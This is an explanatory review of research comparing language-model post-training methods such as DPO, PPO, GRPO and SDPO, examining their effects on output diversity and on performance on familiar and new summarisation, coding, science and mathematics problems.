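| DPO | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 1.07 |

The researchers conclude that online reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes new answers during training, preserves diversity better than training on stored pairs. In these runs, GRPO did preserve more diversity than DPO and slightly more than ORPO. But PPO, which is also an online method, had the lowest semantic diversity of all, and KTO, which uses stored answers, preserved more than GRPO. All of these measurements come from news articles, so they don't establish how much diversity the models lost on Reddit posts.

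Lower diversity isn't always a fault in summaries. The logical score in the table comes from a classifier that estimates the probability that one summary implies or contradicts another. The score is 1, minus the average probability of implication, plus the average probability of contradiction, so a score above 1 means that contradiction was more probable than implication on average. By this measure, some of the variety after SFT came from summaries that contradicted each other about the same article. DPO reduced both semantic diversity and contradiction, while PPO reduced semantic diversity slightly more but left the summaries about as contradictory as after SFT.

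SFT alone can reduce diversity. When Llama's SFT data came from news instead of Reddit, semantic diversity was down to 0.30 after SFT, and it stayed at 0.30 or 0.31 after preference training with every method. Comparing a preference-trained model with only one SFT model may therefore overstate or understate how much diversity preference training removes.

### Adding news articles to the training data

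Developers often have documents from a new domain but no preferences between summaries of them. Karouzos and colleagues tried two ways of using such documents. The simpler one adds the news dataset's own summaries to SFT and still takes all preferences from Reddit. With this SFT mixture, Llama scored 87.72% on Reddit and 68.50% on news after DPO, the best news result without help from a larger model.

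With the same recipe, OLMo reached win rates of 87.78% on Reddit and 66.90% on news, compared with 41.10% and 40.10% after DPO when SFT included no news summaries. The gain of more than 46 points on Reddit from adding news summaries is surprising, especially since SFT alone on the mixture gave only 41.50%. Perhaps the mixture prepared OLMo better to learn from preferences, or perhaps DPO failed to train properly after Reddit-only SFT. Several runs with different seeds would help decide between these explanations.

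The effect of training order is equally hard to interpret. Llama's win rate on news was 56.40% when it trained on news summaries before Reddit summaries, but only 35.22% in the reverse order. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that late training on news made the model lose summarising ability it had learned from Reddit, but the model trained in that order had a Reddit win rate of 61.00%, slightly higher than the 59.57% after Reddit training alone. The later news training appears to have changed very little, and they don't explain why news training worked when it came first.

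The second approach, pseudo-labelling, uses a teacher model to create preference pairs. The teacher, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote three summaries of each news article. The researchers marked every non-empty one as preferred and the dataset's original summary as rejected, then used these pairs for both SFT and preference training. The judge agreed with this labelling in 96.5% of the 200 news pairs the researchers checked.

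Pseudo-labelled SFT raised Llama's news win rate to 83.37%, more than double the rate after SFT on Reddit. Training on a tenth of the synthetic data gave 83.68%, so the amount of data hardly mattered. The Reddit win rate also rose, to 95.70%, even though the training prompts were news articles. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from copying a stronger model's style, which the judge rates highly, and less from learning what makes a good news summary.

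In these runs, news is the training distribution, which makes the news win rate an in-distribution score. Every further stage of preference training lowered it for Llama:

| Training on pseudo-labelled news data | Llama, news | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.37 | 70.54 |
| SFT, then DPO | 78.50 | 72.26 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 80.19 | 68.89 |
| SFT, then PPO | 61.42 | 60.92 |

PPO lowered Llama's score by 22 points and OLMo's by almost 10. This is stronger evidence of an in-distribution loss than the Reddit result, because the loss appears with both models. One possible cause is the reward model's training data, in which a teacher's summary always ranked above an original one. After SFT, the policy already wrote like the teacher, so PPO needed a reward model that could rank two teacher-like summaries, but the training pairs contained no such comparison.

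How much PPO lowered Llama's win rate on Reddit is uncertain. The win rate after pseudo-labelled PPO is 71.87% in the results table but 31.87% in the text of an earlier version. Both figures are far below the SFT model's 95.70%, but only the lower one is below the untrained model's 44.97%.

Pseudo-labelling also reduced semantic diversity to 0.07 or 0.08 with SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO. Diversity remained higher with PPO (0.22) and GRPO (0.25), which better supports the claim that online methods preserve variety. Repeated summaries of one article were similar, and so were summaries of different articles. The DPO model used nearly the same template for articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology. Each summary began with "The article discusses" and went on to say what the author argued, advised or described. The model trained on Reddit preferences had summarised the three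 articles in different ways. The judge saw one summary at a time, so the repetition couldn't affect its verdict.

Karouzos and colleagues recommend pseudo-labelling for constrained tasks where reliability matters most, and mixed SFT or online methods where people want varied writing. The advice about variety follows from their measurements, but the advice about reliability is less well supported, because a judge's preference for a summary doesn't show that it is accurate.

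### Earlier and broader comparisons

Kirk and colleagues had already reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that PPO transfers better than SFT but makes outputs less diverse. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, here means PPO with a learned reward model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, likewise describes impressive generalisation to new prompts alongside a narrow range of outputs. The Llama results on news fit this account well, since PPO beat SFT by nearly 24 points while semantic diversity fell by more than half. OLMo's gain of 2.7 points supports it much less.

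Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, extended the comparison by Kirk and colleagues to more methods and replaced the single win rate with separate scores for qualities such as factuality, conciseness and safety. They started with LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, after SFT on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, and then trained it on preferences about instructions and safety. Llama-3.1-70B compared each answer with a reference answer, and each score is the share of answers rated at least as good as the reference.

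Their conciseness scores include a clear in-distribution loss. The table gives the scores as percentages, measured at a low sampling temperature, which makes the models' word choices less random.

| Training | New AlpacaFarm instructions | Reddit summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.3 | 53.8 | 12.5 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 54.3 | 9.9 |
| DPO | 49.0 | 54.1 | −5.1 |
| KTO | 43.0 | 54.4 | −11.4 |

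On a test with 1,033 prompts, DPO lowered conciseness on familiar instructions by 17 points and KTO by 23. All four models scored between 53.8% and 54.4% on Reddit summaries, so the negative gaps for DPO and KTO there come from their losses on familiar instructions, as with PPO in the Reddit experiment. Janiak and colleagues nevertheless write that both methods did exceptionally well on these summaries. On AlpacaEval, another set of unfamiliar instructions, DPO scored 31.7% for conciseness, compared with 53.4% for SFT.

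The preference data probably caused much of this loss, because its annotators generally favoured longer answers. A model that learns this preference will be less concise on new prompts from the same source, but that may be what the annotators wanted. In-distribution factuality did not fall with DPO or KTO. It was 76.1% after SFT, 77.9% after DPO and 78.3% after KTO.

PPO kept nearly all of the SFT model's conciseness even though its reward model seems to have favoured longer answers too. Best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model with this reward model lowered conciseness from 66.3% to 60.1%. The researchers had tuned PPO's penalty to keep the KL divergence below 6, because above that level the model wrongly refused many more harmless requests. This limit may have prevented a larger loss of conciseness. With this limit, PPO left in-distribution factuality unchanged at 76.2% and improved safety,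 which makes the results a useful contrast with those of Karouzos and colleagues.

The judge was least reliable on conciseness, where it agreed with human annotators 63.2% of the time, compared with 77.6% for factuality and 98.4% for safety. The direction of the DPO result is still plausible, because Janiak and colleagues also observed that DPO models tended to write long answers, but the exact size of the loss is less certain.

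Their safety results strongly favour feedback training, but part of the improvement comes from the data. On DataAdvisor, an unfamiliar set of harmful requests, the SFT model gave a harmful answer 91% of the time, DPO 2.6% and PPO 0.4%. The SFT stage used no dedicated safety data, while the later stages trained on thousands of safety examples. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from DPO and PPO themselves, and how much any method would have gained from those examples.

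Janiak and colleagues also found that the loss of diversity depends on the measure used. On new AlpacaFarm instructions, at a temperature of 1.0, a score that averages differences in wording, meaning and logical implication was slightly higher after DPO (0.474) and PPO (0.480) than after SFT (0.469). Differences in meaning alone were smaller after DPO and PPO than after SFT.

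## Learning from feedback on code and science questions

A computer can check a program or a multiple-choice answer, so experiments on these tasks avoid the doubts about judges raised by the summary and advice results. Their results still depend on which problems are in the test. A method called SDPO beat GRPO at programming by more than seven points on a test that reused the training problems. On separate problems from the same collection, two models did not improve after SDPO, and a third got about ten points worse.

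### How SDPO works

GRPO trains a model using one number per answer. If a program fails, every token in it gets the same penalty, including the lines that were correct. If all the answers in a group fail, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. The software that runs the program usually reports more than the failure. It may name the error, such as a division by zero, and give the line and the input that caused it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), a method designed to use this information.

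Distillation usually trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of a stronger one, the teacher. In SDPO the teacher is the same model with more information in its prompt. For each question, the student first writes a group of answers, and the software checks them. The teacher's prompt then contains the question, a successful answer from the group if there is one, and any error messages from the failed attempt. With this prompt, the model goes through the student's original answer and computes the probabilities of the possible next tokens at each position. It writes no new answer at this stage, so the extra cost is small. Training then moves the student's probabilities, computed without the extra information, towards the teacher's:

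loss = Σ_t KL(π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t))

Here x is the question, f is the feedback, and y_<t is the part of the student's answer before token t. The sum runs over all tokens in the answer. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise it could also lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B ends the range at n + 1, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose that after the "n" the student gives "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The KL divergence at this position is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. The divergence is close to zero at positions where the feedback changes nothing. The loss therefore falls mostly on the mistake, whereas GRPO would have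 penalised the whole function.

SDPO works only if the teacher stays stable. When the teacher changed as fast as the student, accuracy on a coding benchmark peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy peaked at 48.8% with the teacher frozen at its starting point, and at about 50% with a teacher that changed slowly. Accuracy also depended on the kind of feedback. It was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with a successful answer alone, and 48.3% with both.

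### What the original tests measured

The coding benchmark was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. Hübotter and colleagues note that SDPO's 48.8% is higher than the 40.5% listed on the benchmark's public leaderboard for Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

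However, they trained on all 131 problems. Each problem comes with unit tests, which run a program on a given input and check its output. The researchers used a random half of each problem's tests in training and all of them for validation, a setup they compare to programming contests, where entrants see only some of the tests. The 48.8% therefore measures how well the model solves problems it was trained on, and half of the tests behind the score were also used in training. It isn't comparable with the leaderboard score of a model that wasn't trained on these problems.

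Training on the test problem is legitimate if the aim is to solve that problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran SDPO on one very hard problem at a time, and it found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

Hübotter and colleagues did keep training and test questions separate for science questions and tool use. SDPO averaged 70.2% across five subjects and two models, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and its answers were less than a third as long. These averages use each run's highest test score within five hours, so they hide any later decline.

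### The coding test with separate problems

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the coding experiment with a different split. They divided the LiveCodeBench problems into two halves of about 65 each and trained on only one half. They trained three models with SDPO and with GRPO for 200 steps, four times each with different random seeds.

The table gives percentage accuracy on the held-out problems, with the standard deviation over the four runs. The starting scores come from the GRPO runs.

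| Model | Before training | SDPO, step 80 | GRPO, step 80 | GRPO, step 200 | SDPO, change by step 200 | GRPO, change by step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6 ± 1.0 | 30.1 ± 0.7 | 33.3 ± 1.9 | 34.3 ± 0.5 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.6 ± 0.4 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 36.4 ± 3.7 | 38.5 ± 2.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 31.5 ± 1.8 | 25.2 ± 1.0 | 32.7 ± 1.2 | 34.1 ± 0.8 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

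Olmo clearly got worse in distribution under SDPO. Its held-out accuracy had dropped by about six points by step 80, several times the variation between runs, and it ended at 21.0%, compared with 34.1% under GRPO.

The Qwen results are better described as a failure to improve than as a decline. With about 65 test problems, a fall of 2.5 points is fewer than two problems, and a fall of 0.5 points is about a third of a problem. The standard deviations in the table measure how much the runs differed on the same problems. They don't include the uncertainty from which problems happened to be in the held-out set, which could shift a score near 30% by up to about six points (one standard error). This uncertainty matters less when comparing SDPO with GRPO on the same problems, and GRPO finished ahead on all three models. But at step 80, the 2.5-point gap between the two methods on Qwen3-14B was within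 the variation between runs.

Adhinarta and colleagues don't explain how they assigned problems to the two sets. The sets were not perfectly matched, since the Qwen models began at about 26% and 29% on the training problems, four or five points lower than on the held-out ones. The mismatch affects comparisons between the sets more than it affects the changes within each.

SDPO looked as good on the training problems as claimed in the original paper. The next table gives accuracy at step 80, about where the original runs ended.

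| Model | Tests used in training, SDPO | Tests used in training, GRPO | New tests, SDPO | New tests, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 ± 0.7 | 43.8 ± 2.4 | 44.1 ± 1.0 | 41.2 ± 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.2 ± 1.3 | 45.4 ± 1.8 | 43.0 ± 0.2 | 41.8 ± 1.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 52.9 ± 2.3 | 39.7 ± 1.3 | 48.5 ± 1.4 | 36.2 ± 2.3 |

By step 200, SDPO had raised accuracy on the training problems by 23.1, 22.5 and 18.3 points when measured with the tests used in training, and by 18.4, 17.2 and 16.7 points with new tests. Most of the gain carried over to new tests but not to new problems. Adhinarta and colleagues suggest that it carried over to new tests because all of a problem's tests check the same specification. A program that passes half of them is usually correct and passes the rest. Holding back some of a problem's tests is therefore a poor way to measure generalisation in programming.

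SDPO's lead on the training problems was also temporary for the Qwen models. GRPO kept improving and overtook it after about 160 steps. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO finished at 50.9% on the tests used in training and SDPO at 48.9%. SDPO stayed ahead on the training problems only with Olmo, which also lost the most on new problems.

A likely explanation is that SDPO taught the models particular solutions. The teacher's prompt often contains a successful program, so matching the teacher makes that program, or one like it, more probable. Adhinarta and colleagues sampled eight programs per training problem from the SDPO and GRPO versions of Qwen3-14B, and the SDPO version wrote fewer structurally different programs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reports a related effect, in which drawing more answers from a self-distilled model stops improving the chance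 that one is correct.

The small training set probably made this worse. Each step used 32 problems, so 200 steps meant nearly 100 passes over the same 65 or so problems. GRPO trained on the same problems for the same number of steps and still improved on new ones, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. But we can't tell from this experiment how SDPO would do with thousands of problems, each seen only a few times.

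### Science questions and tool use

The original split was sound for science and tool use, so Adhinarta and colleagues examined performance outside the training subject. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on biology, chemistry, materials science, physics and tool use, then tested each trained model on all five. The science questions are multiple-choice. In the tool-use task, the model reads a description of some software and a user's request, then writes the matching command.

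The table shows accuracy after 200 steps, as a percentage on held-out questions from the training subject and as an average change in percentage points on the other four subjects. The ranges are standard deviations over four runs.

| Trained on | Same subject, before | Same subject, SDPO | Same subject, GRPO | Other four, SDPO | Other four, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 ± 4.9 | 51.0 ± 2.2 | −12.8 ± 0.8 | +1.2 ± 0.9 |
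| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 ± 0.6 | 68.9 ± 1.1 | −16.6 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 0.4 |
| Materials | 59.0 | 73.5 ± 3.3 | 76.2 ± 1.6 | −7.1 ± 4.0 | +1.2 ± 0.7 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 ± 4.3 | 72.4 ± 5.2 | −12.5 ± 4.6 | +0.9 ± 0.1 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 ± 4.5 | 66.3 ± 0.7 | +0.9 ± 1.8 | −2.1 ± 1.2 |
| Average, same subject | 49.6 | 66.1 | 67.0 | | |

Models trained with SDPO and GRPO did about equally well on average in the subject they were trained on. But training on any science subject with SDPO lowered the average score on the other four by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly. A developer who looked only at in-distribution scores would not see this difference.

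Training on tool use with SDPO raised the average on the science subjects by 0.9 points, well within the variation between runs, while training with GRPO lowered it by 2.1. SDPO also lowered accuracy on tool use, from 57.9% to 53.5%. This is another possible in-distribution loss, but it is less certain than Olmo's loss in programming because accuracy varied across the four runs by about as much as it dropped. Hübotter and colleagues had reported 68.5% for SDPO with the same model and task. Their figure is the best score during training, while 53.5% is the score after 200 steps, so an early peak followed by a decline could explain much of the gap.

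The losses also varied widely between tests. After SDPO on physics, about nine tenths of the average loss came from tool use, where accuracy fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points between runs. The same models gained three to four points on biology and chemistry and lost 12 on materials science. Some runs may have stopped writing commands in the required format after practising only multiple-choice questions. But format can't explain all the losses. SDPO on biology didn't harm tool use, but it lowered accuracy on materials science by 26 points and on physics by 21, and these tests are also multiple-choice. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) links losses on unfamiliar problems to training that suppresses expressions of uncertainty.

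SDPO trained with a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, which weakens the comparison. Adhinarta and colleagues used the original paper's rate for SDPO but found that GRPO was unstable at that rate. A higher rate can move a model further from its starting point, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that such movement often goes with forgetting. Some of the loss may therefore come from the learning rate rather than self-distillation. Running SDPO at the lower rate until it reached the same in-domain accuracy would help separate the two effects.

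Hübotter and colleagues had found much less damage outside the training task. After training on code, Qwen3-8B's average score on tests of instruction following, open-ended requests and general knowledge fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Those runs used different training data and tests and ended after about 80 steps, so the results don't contradict each other. Together, they suggest that SDPO's effect on other tasks depends heavily on the training data and the length of training.

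### Whether an update helps on new problems

Adhinarta and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training updates themselves. Let J(θ) be a model's average reward on held-out problems, where θ stands for all its parameters. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises that reward fastest. If training takes a small step of size η in some other direction g, then

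J(θ + ηg) − J(θ) ≈ η × (∇J · g)

The step helps on held-out problems if the inner product is positive and hurts if it is negative. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A step with a similarity of 0.12 brings 12% of the improvement that an equally long step along ∇J would. Two random directions in a model with eight billion parameters would typically have a similarity of about 0.00001, so 0.12 is far above chance.

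In theory, SDPO's updates should raise reward if the teacher is ideal, meaning that it is the best policy π* for a reward R under a KL penalty, with the student π as the reference model. For every answer, log(π/π*) would then equal a constant minus R/β. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so reducing the KL divergence between student and teacher would be the same as increasing the expected reward. Showing a model a correct solution doesn't guarantee that it becomes this ideal teacher, but the gradient test gives some indication of how close it comes.

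The researchers estimated ∇J from GRPO's gradient on the held-out coding problems and compared it with both methods' gradients on the training problems. They computed all the gradients before training began. The errors measure how much the result varies when one of the four seeds is left out.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 ± 0.011 | −0.167 ± 0.063 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 ± 0.042 | +0.013 ± 0.112 |
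| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 ± 0.091 | +0.062 ± 0.028 |

SDPO was less aligned with the held-out gradient than GRPO on all three models. It clearly pointed against that gradient only on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-14B, the errors are too large to distinguish the two methods.

The estimates of ∇J are noisy. Adhinarta and colleagues report a noise measure of 2.0 for Qwen3-8B and Olmo and 3.2 for Qwen3-14B, where a gradient of pure noise averaged over four seeds would score about 4. Noise pulls a measured similarity towards zero. It should affect GRPO's figures more than SDPO's, because GRPO's training gradients are noisy too, while SDPO's hardly vary between seeds. The true gap between the methods may therefore be larger than the table suggests. SDPO's training signal is steady, as its designers wanted, but the signal from these problems has little to do with reward on new ones.

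The test is less informative about a whole training run. It covers only the first small step, and even that step doesn't follow g exactly because the optimiser rescales each parameter's gradient before updating the model. Olmo's similarity under SDPO, for example, was slightly positive, but its held-out accuracy then fell by 9.9 points. Conversely, in the same paper's mathematics experiments, SFT on worked solutions had a similarity of −0.075 with the held-out gradient for Qwen3-8B, yet it raised the model's accuracy from 19.3% to 50.0% when the model answered without its usual long reasoning.

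The test also can't distinguish a bad teacher from one that is useful only on the training problems. The theoretical argument concerns reward on the training problems, but the researchers measured alignment with reward on other problems. The argument also concerns the probability of whole answers, while SDPO's loss compares next-token probabilities one position at a time. Adhinarta and colleagues conclude that the teacher isn't close to ideal. The results make that plausible, but they more directly support the narrower claim that SDPO's first updates help less on new problems than GRPO's do.

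### Written critiques with a reward

Other ways of learning from feedback have improved results on separate test data. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with written critiques from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. During training, the model wrote an answer, received a critique and revised the answer. It received no critique at test time, so it had to do better on its first attempt.

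Their self-distillation method trains the model to give the revised answer in response to the original prompt. Unlike SDPO, it weights each revised answer by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts were correct, a correct revision gets a weight of +0.75 and an incorrect one −0.25, so the model learns to avoid incorrect revisions. If every revision is correct, each still gets +0.75. Subtracting the average reward of the revisions instead, as GRPO normally would, would make all the weights zero in this case, when the critiques worked best. Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique alongside the usual reinforcement learning.

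The table shows first-attempt scores, as percentages for puzzles and mathematics and out of 10 for writing. "GRPO with critiques" applies ordinary GRPO to both attempts and includes the critique in the prompt for the second.

| Test (training data) | Before | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
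| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (LitBench) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

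The mathematics training problems came from DAPO and DeepMath, and the test problems came from other collections, so the mathematics scores measure some transfer within one subject. WritingBench measures broader transfer, because the model had trained only on the stories in LitBench and WritingBench also contains other kinds of writing. The puzzle scores and the LitBench score measure performance on the same kind of task as the training data.

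Both methods beat GRPO on every test, but the largest gains were on familiar kinds of task, as Song and colleagues also note. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, feedback modelling more than doubled GRPO's accuracy. The two methods gained between two and eight points over GRPO on MATH500, and less than one point out of 10 on WritingBench. The best gain on AIME24 was three points, which is about one problem because the test has only 30. Song and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

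The content of the critiques mattered. Replacing each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct made self-distillation do worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Including critiques in the prompt wasn't enough by itself, since GRPO with critiques did about as well as plain GRPO on most tests, though Binary Matrix was a large exception.

These results don't count in SDPO's favor, because the methods differ in two ways. The critiques came from a far stronger model, which could supply knowledge that the learner lacked, while SDPO's teacher has only the model's own successful answers and the error messages. Song and colleagues' objective also includes the reward directly, whereas SDPO uses it only to help decide what goes into the teacher's prompt. Hübotter and colleagues tried a mixture that gave GRPO's signal a weight of 0.9 and SDPO's 0.1. It was much better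 than SDPO alone for the smallest Qwen3 model and slightly worse for stronger ones, but they measured this on the original coding test, which includes the training problems. Adhinarta and colleagues didn't study such mixtures, so we don't yet know whether adding a reward would prevent the losses on new problems.

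## Learning from solutions in mathematics

SDPO did poorly on new coding problems after training on only about 65 problems, so the small training set may be partly responsible. But in mathematics, SDPO lowered performance even when trained on about 14,000 different problems. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues attribute this to the style of the teacher's reasoning. The teacher is a copy of the model that can see a solution, so it writes short, confident reasoning. The student learns to write the same way but has no solution to rely on at test time.

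### How a solution changes the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before giving a final answer, and they often interrupt it with words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Kim, Luo and colleagues call this epistemic verbalization, meaning that the model puts its uncertainty into words. They measure it by counting how often ten words appear: *wait*, *hmm*, *perhaps*, *maybe*, *actually*, *alternatively*, *seems*, *might*, *likely* and *check*.

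They define the richness of a hint c as the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the ideal answer y* to a question x:

I(y*; c | x) = H(y* | x) − H(y* | x, c)

H is entropy, which is 2 bits when four answers are equally likely and 1 bit when two are, so a hint that rules out two of the four has a richness of 1 bit.

The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B four kinds of prompt for 100 problems that it normally solved between 12.5% and 50% of the time. The full solution was a correct answer with its long reasoning. The write-up was the short explanation that follows the reasoning. For the remaining hint, the model wrote a new answer while it could see the full solution, and the prompt then contained only that new answer. The last column of the table is the average word count divided by the average length.

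| Hint in the prompt | Correct (%) | Length (tokens) | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Write-up only | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| New answer based on the solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The number of uncertainty words fell by 95% when the full solution was visible. Much of that drop came from shorter answers, but the number of uncertainty words per token also fell by about two thirds.

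Kim, Luo and colleagues conclude that richer hints produce more confident reasoning, although they ranked the hints' richness by argument, without measuring it. The full solution must be at least as rich as any part of it or a new answer based on it, but the new answer isn't necessarily richer than the write-up. When given the write-up, which normally includes the final result, the model still reasoned for almost as long as with no hint. Having a complete line of reasoning to follow seems to shorten the answer far more than knowing the result does.

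### Correct answers that make a model worse

To test whether this style affects ability, the researchers collected two sets of 800 correct answers from the same model. The model wrote one set without a hint, using about 12,000 tokens per answer, and the other with the full solution provided, using about 2,000. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each set with SFT. AIME24 and AIME25 are American contest papers with 30 problems each, AMC23 has 40 easier contest problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

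| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Answers written without a hint | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Answers written with the solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Training on the solution-guided answers lowered AIME24 accuracy by almost 35 points and MATH500 accuracy by almost 27. Training on the unguided answers changed each AIME score by about one problem, which could be chance. The guided set contains about a sixth as many tokens as the unguided set, so more training text doesn't explain the larger loss.

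This experiment shows that training on correct answers can harm a model's performance. The guided answers contain fewer uncertainty words, are 10,000 tokens shorter, and leave out much of the searching and checking that a model without the solution would use to reach the result, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences causes the harm.

### SDPO against GRPO

Kim, Luo and colleagues next compared SDPO with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a large collection of mathematics problems. They froze the teacher at the starting model, which worked better here than letting it change slowly. When they gave the teacher full solutions, the DeepSeek model's training score dropped sharply, then recovered gradually but stayed below GRPO's throughout.

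This training score is more informative than the one in the coding experiment. At each step, the model answers a batch of problems before training on them. The 25,600 problems drawn over 100 steps included about 14,000 different ones, so nearly every problem was new to the model early in training. The initial drop in the score is therefore close to a measure of lost in-distribution performance, although a separate test set from the same collection would be cleaner evidence.

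On tests from other sources, GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME24 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC23. SDPO lowered it by 40.7% and about 15%. The paper doesn't state whether these drops are percentage points or shares of the starting score, but they are probably shares. On AIME24, it also reports drops of 12.1% for Qwen3-8B and 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B. Adhinarta and colleagues measured a starting score of 46.7% for Qwen3-1.7B, and Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, measured 50.2%, so a loss of 45.9 points would leave that model below 5%. If the drops are shares, the DeepSeek model fell to about 32% on AIME24 and 76% on AMC23, losing 22 and 13 points.

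The runs with Qwen3-8B show that two methods can reach similar training scores but perform differently on other tests. This model can reason at length before answering, in its thinking mode, or answer directly. With thinking on and only the write-up as the teacher's hint, SDPO reached a training score comparable to GRPO's. However, SDPO's accuracy on AIME24 kept falling as training continued, while GRPO's stayed roughly level.

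SDPO doesn't always lower mathematics scores. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AMC23 rose from 67% to 73% while its answers became about half as long. Its accuracy on AIME24 fell from 25% to 23%, a difference of less than one problem. GRPO raised AMC23 accuracy much more. The gain reported in the paper is around 36 points, which would put the score above 100%, so it is probably a relative gain of 36%, to about 91%.

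As in the coding and science experiments, SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, so the higher rate could have caused the decline. The researchers ruled this out by lowering SDPO's rate to match GRPO's. The decline was slower, but the model ended up with the same reasoning behaviour.

One AIME24 problem illustrates this kind of mistake. It asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The first condition makes the two digits in each column add up to 9. Combined with the second, it makes the digits in the top row add up to 8, which leaves 45 grids. The SDPO model derived both facts but left out the top-row sum when counting, and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It checked only the example grid from the question, which passed. The GRPO model repeatedly returned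 to the conditions and answered 45. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't establish how often such mistakes occur.

### Are the missing words the cause?

SDPO puts more pressure on words that express uncertainty than on most others. The KL divergence between student and teacher was 1.9 to 6.8 times as large at these words as at an average token, and was largest for "Hmm". SDPO also made the DeepSeek model's next-token predictions more certain, lowering their average entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it to 0.401. SDPO barely changed the entropy of Qwen3-8B in its direct-answer mode.

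Kim, Luo and colleagues penalised the ten words during GRPO to test whether losing them lowers performance. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same value, called the advantage. The researchers capped it at −0.5 for the ten words. In a correct answer with an advantage of +1, a "wait" therefore received −0.5, while the other tokens kept their +1. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than under SDPO.

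This is the best evidence that suppressing uncertainty contributes to the drop in performance. But "wait" often introduces a check, so a model that learns to avoid the word may also stop checking. Training with the same penalty on ten equally common neutral words would show how much of the drop comes from penalising any common words.

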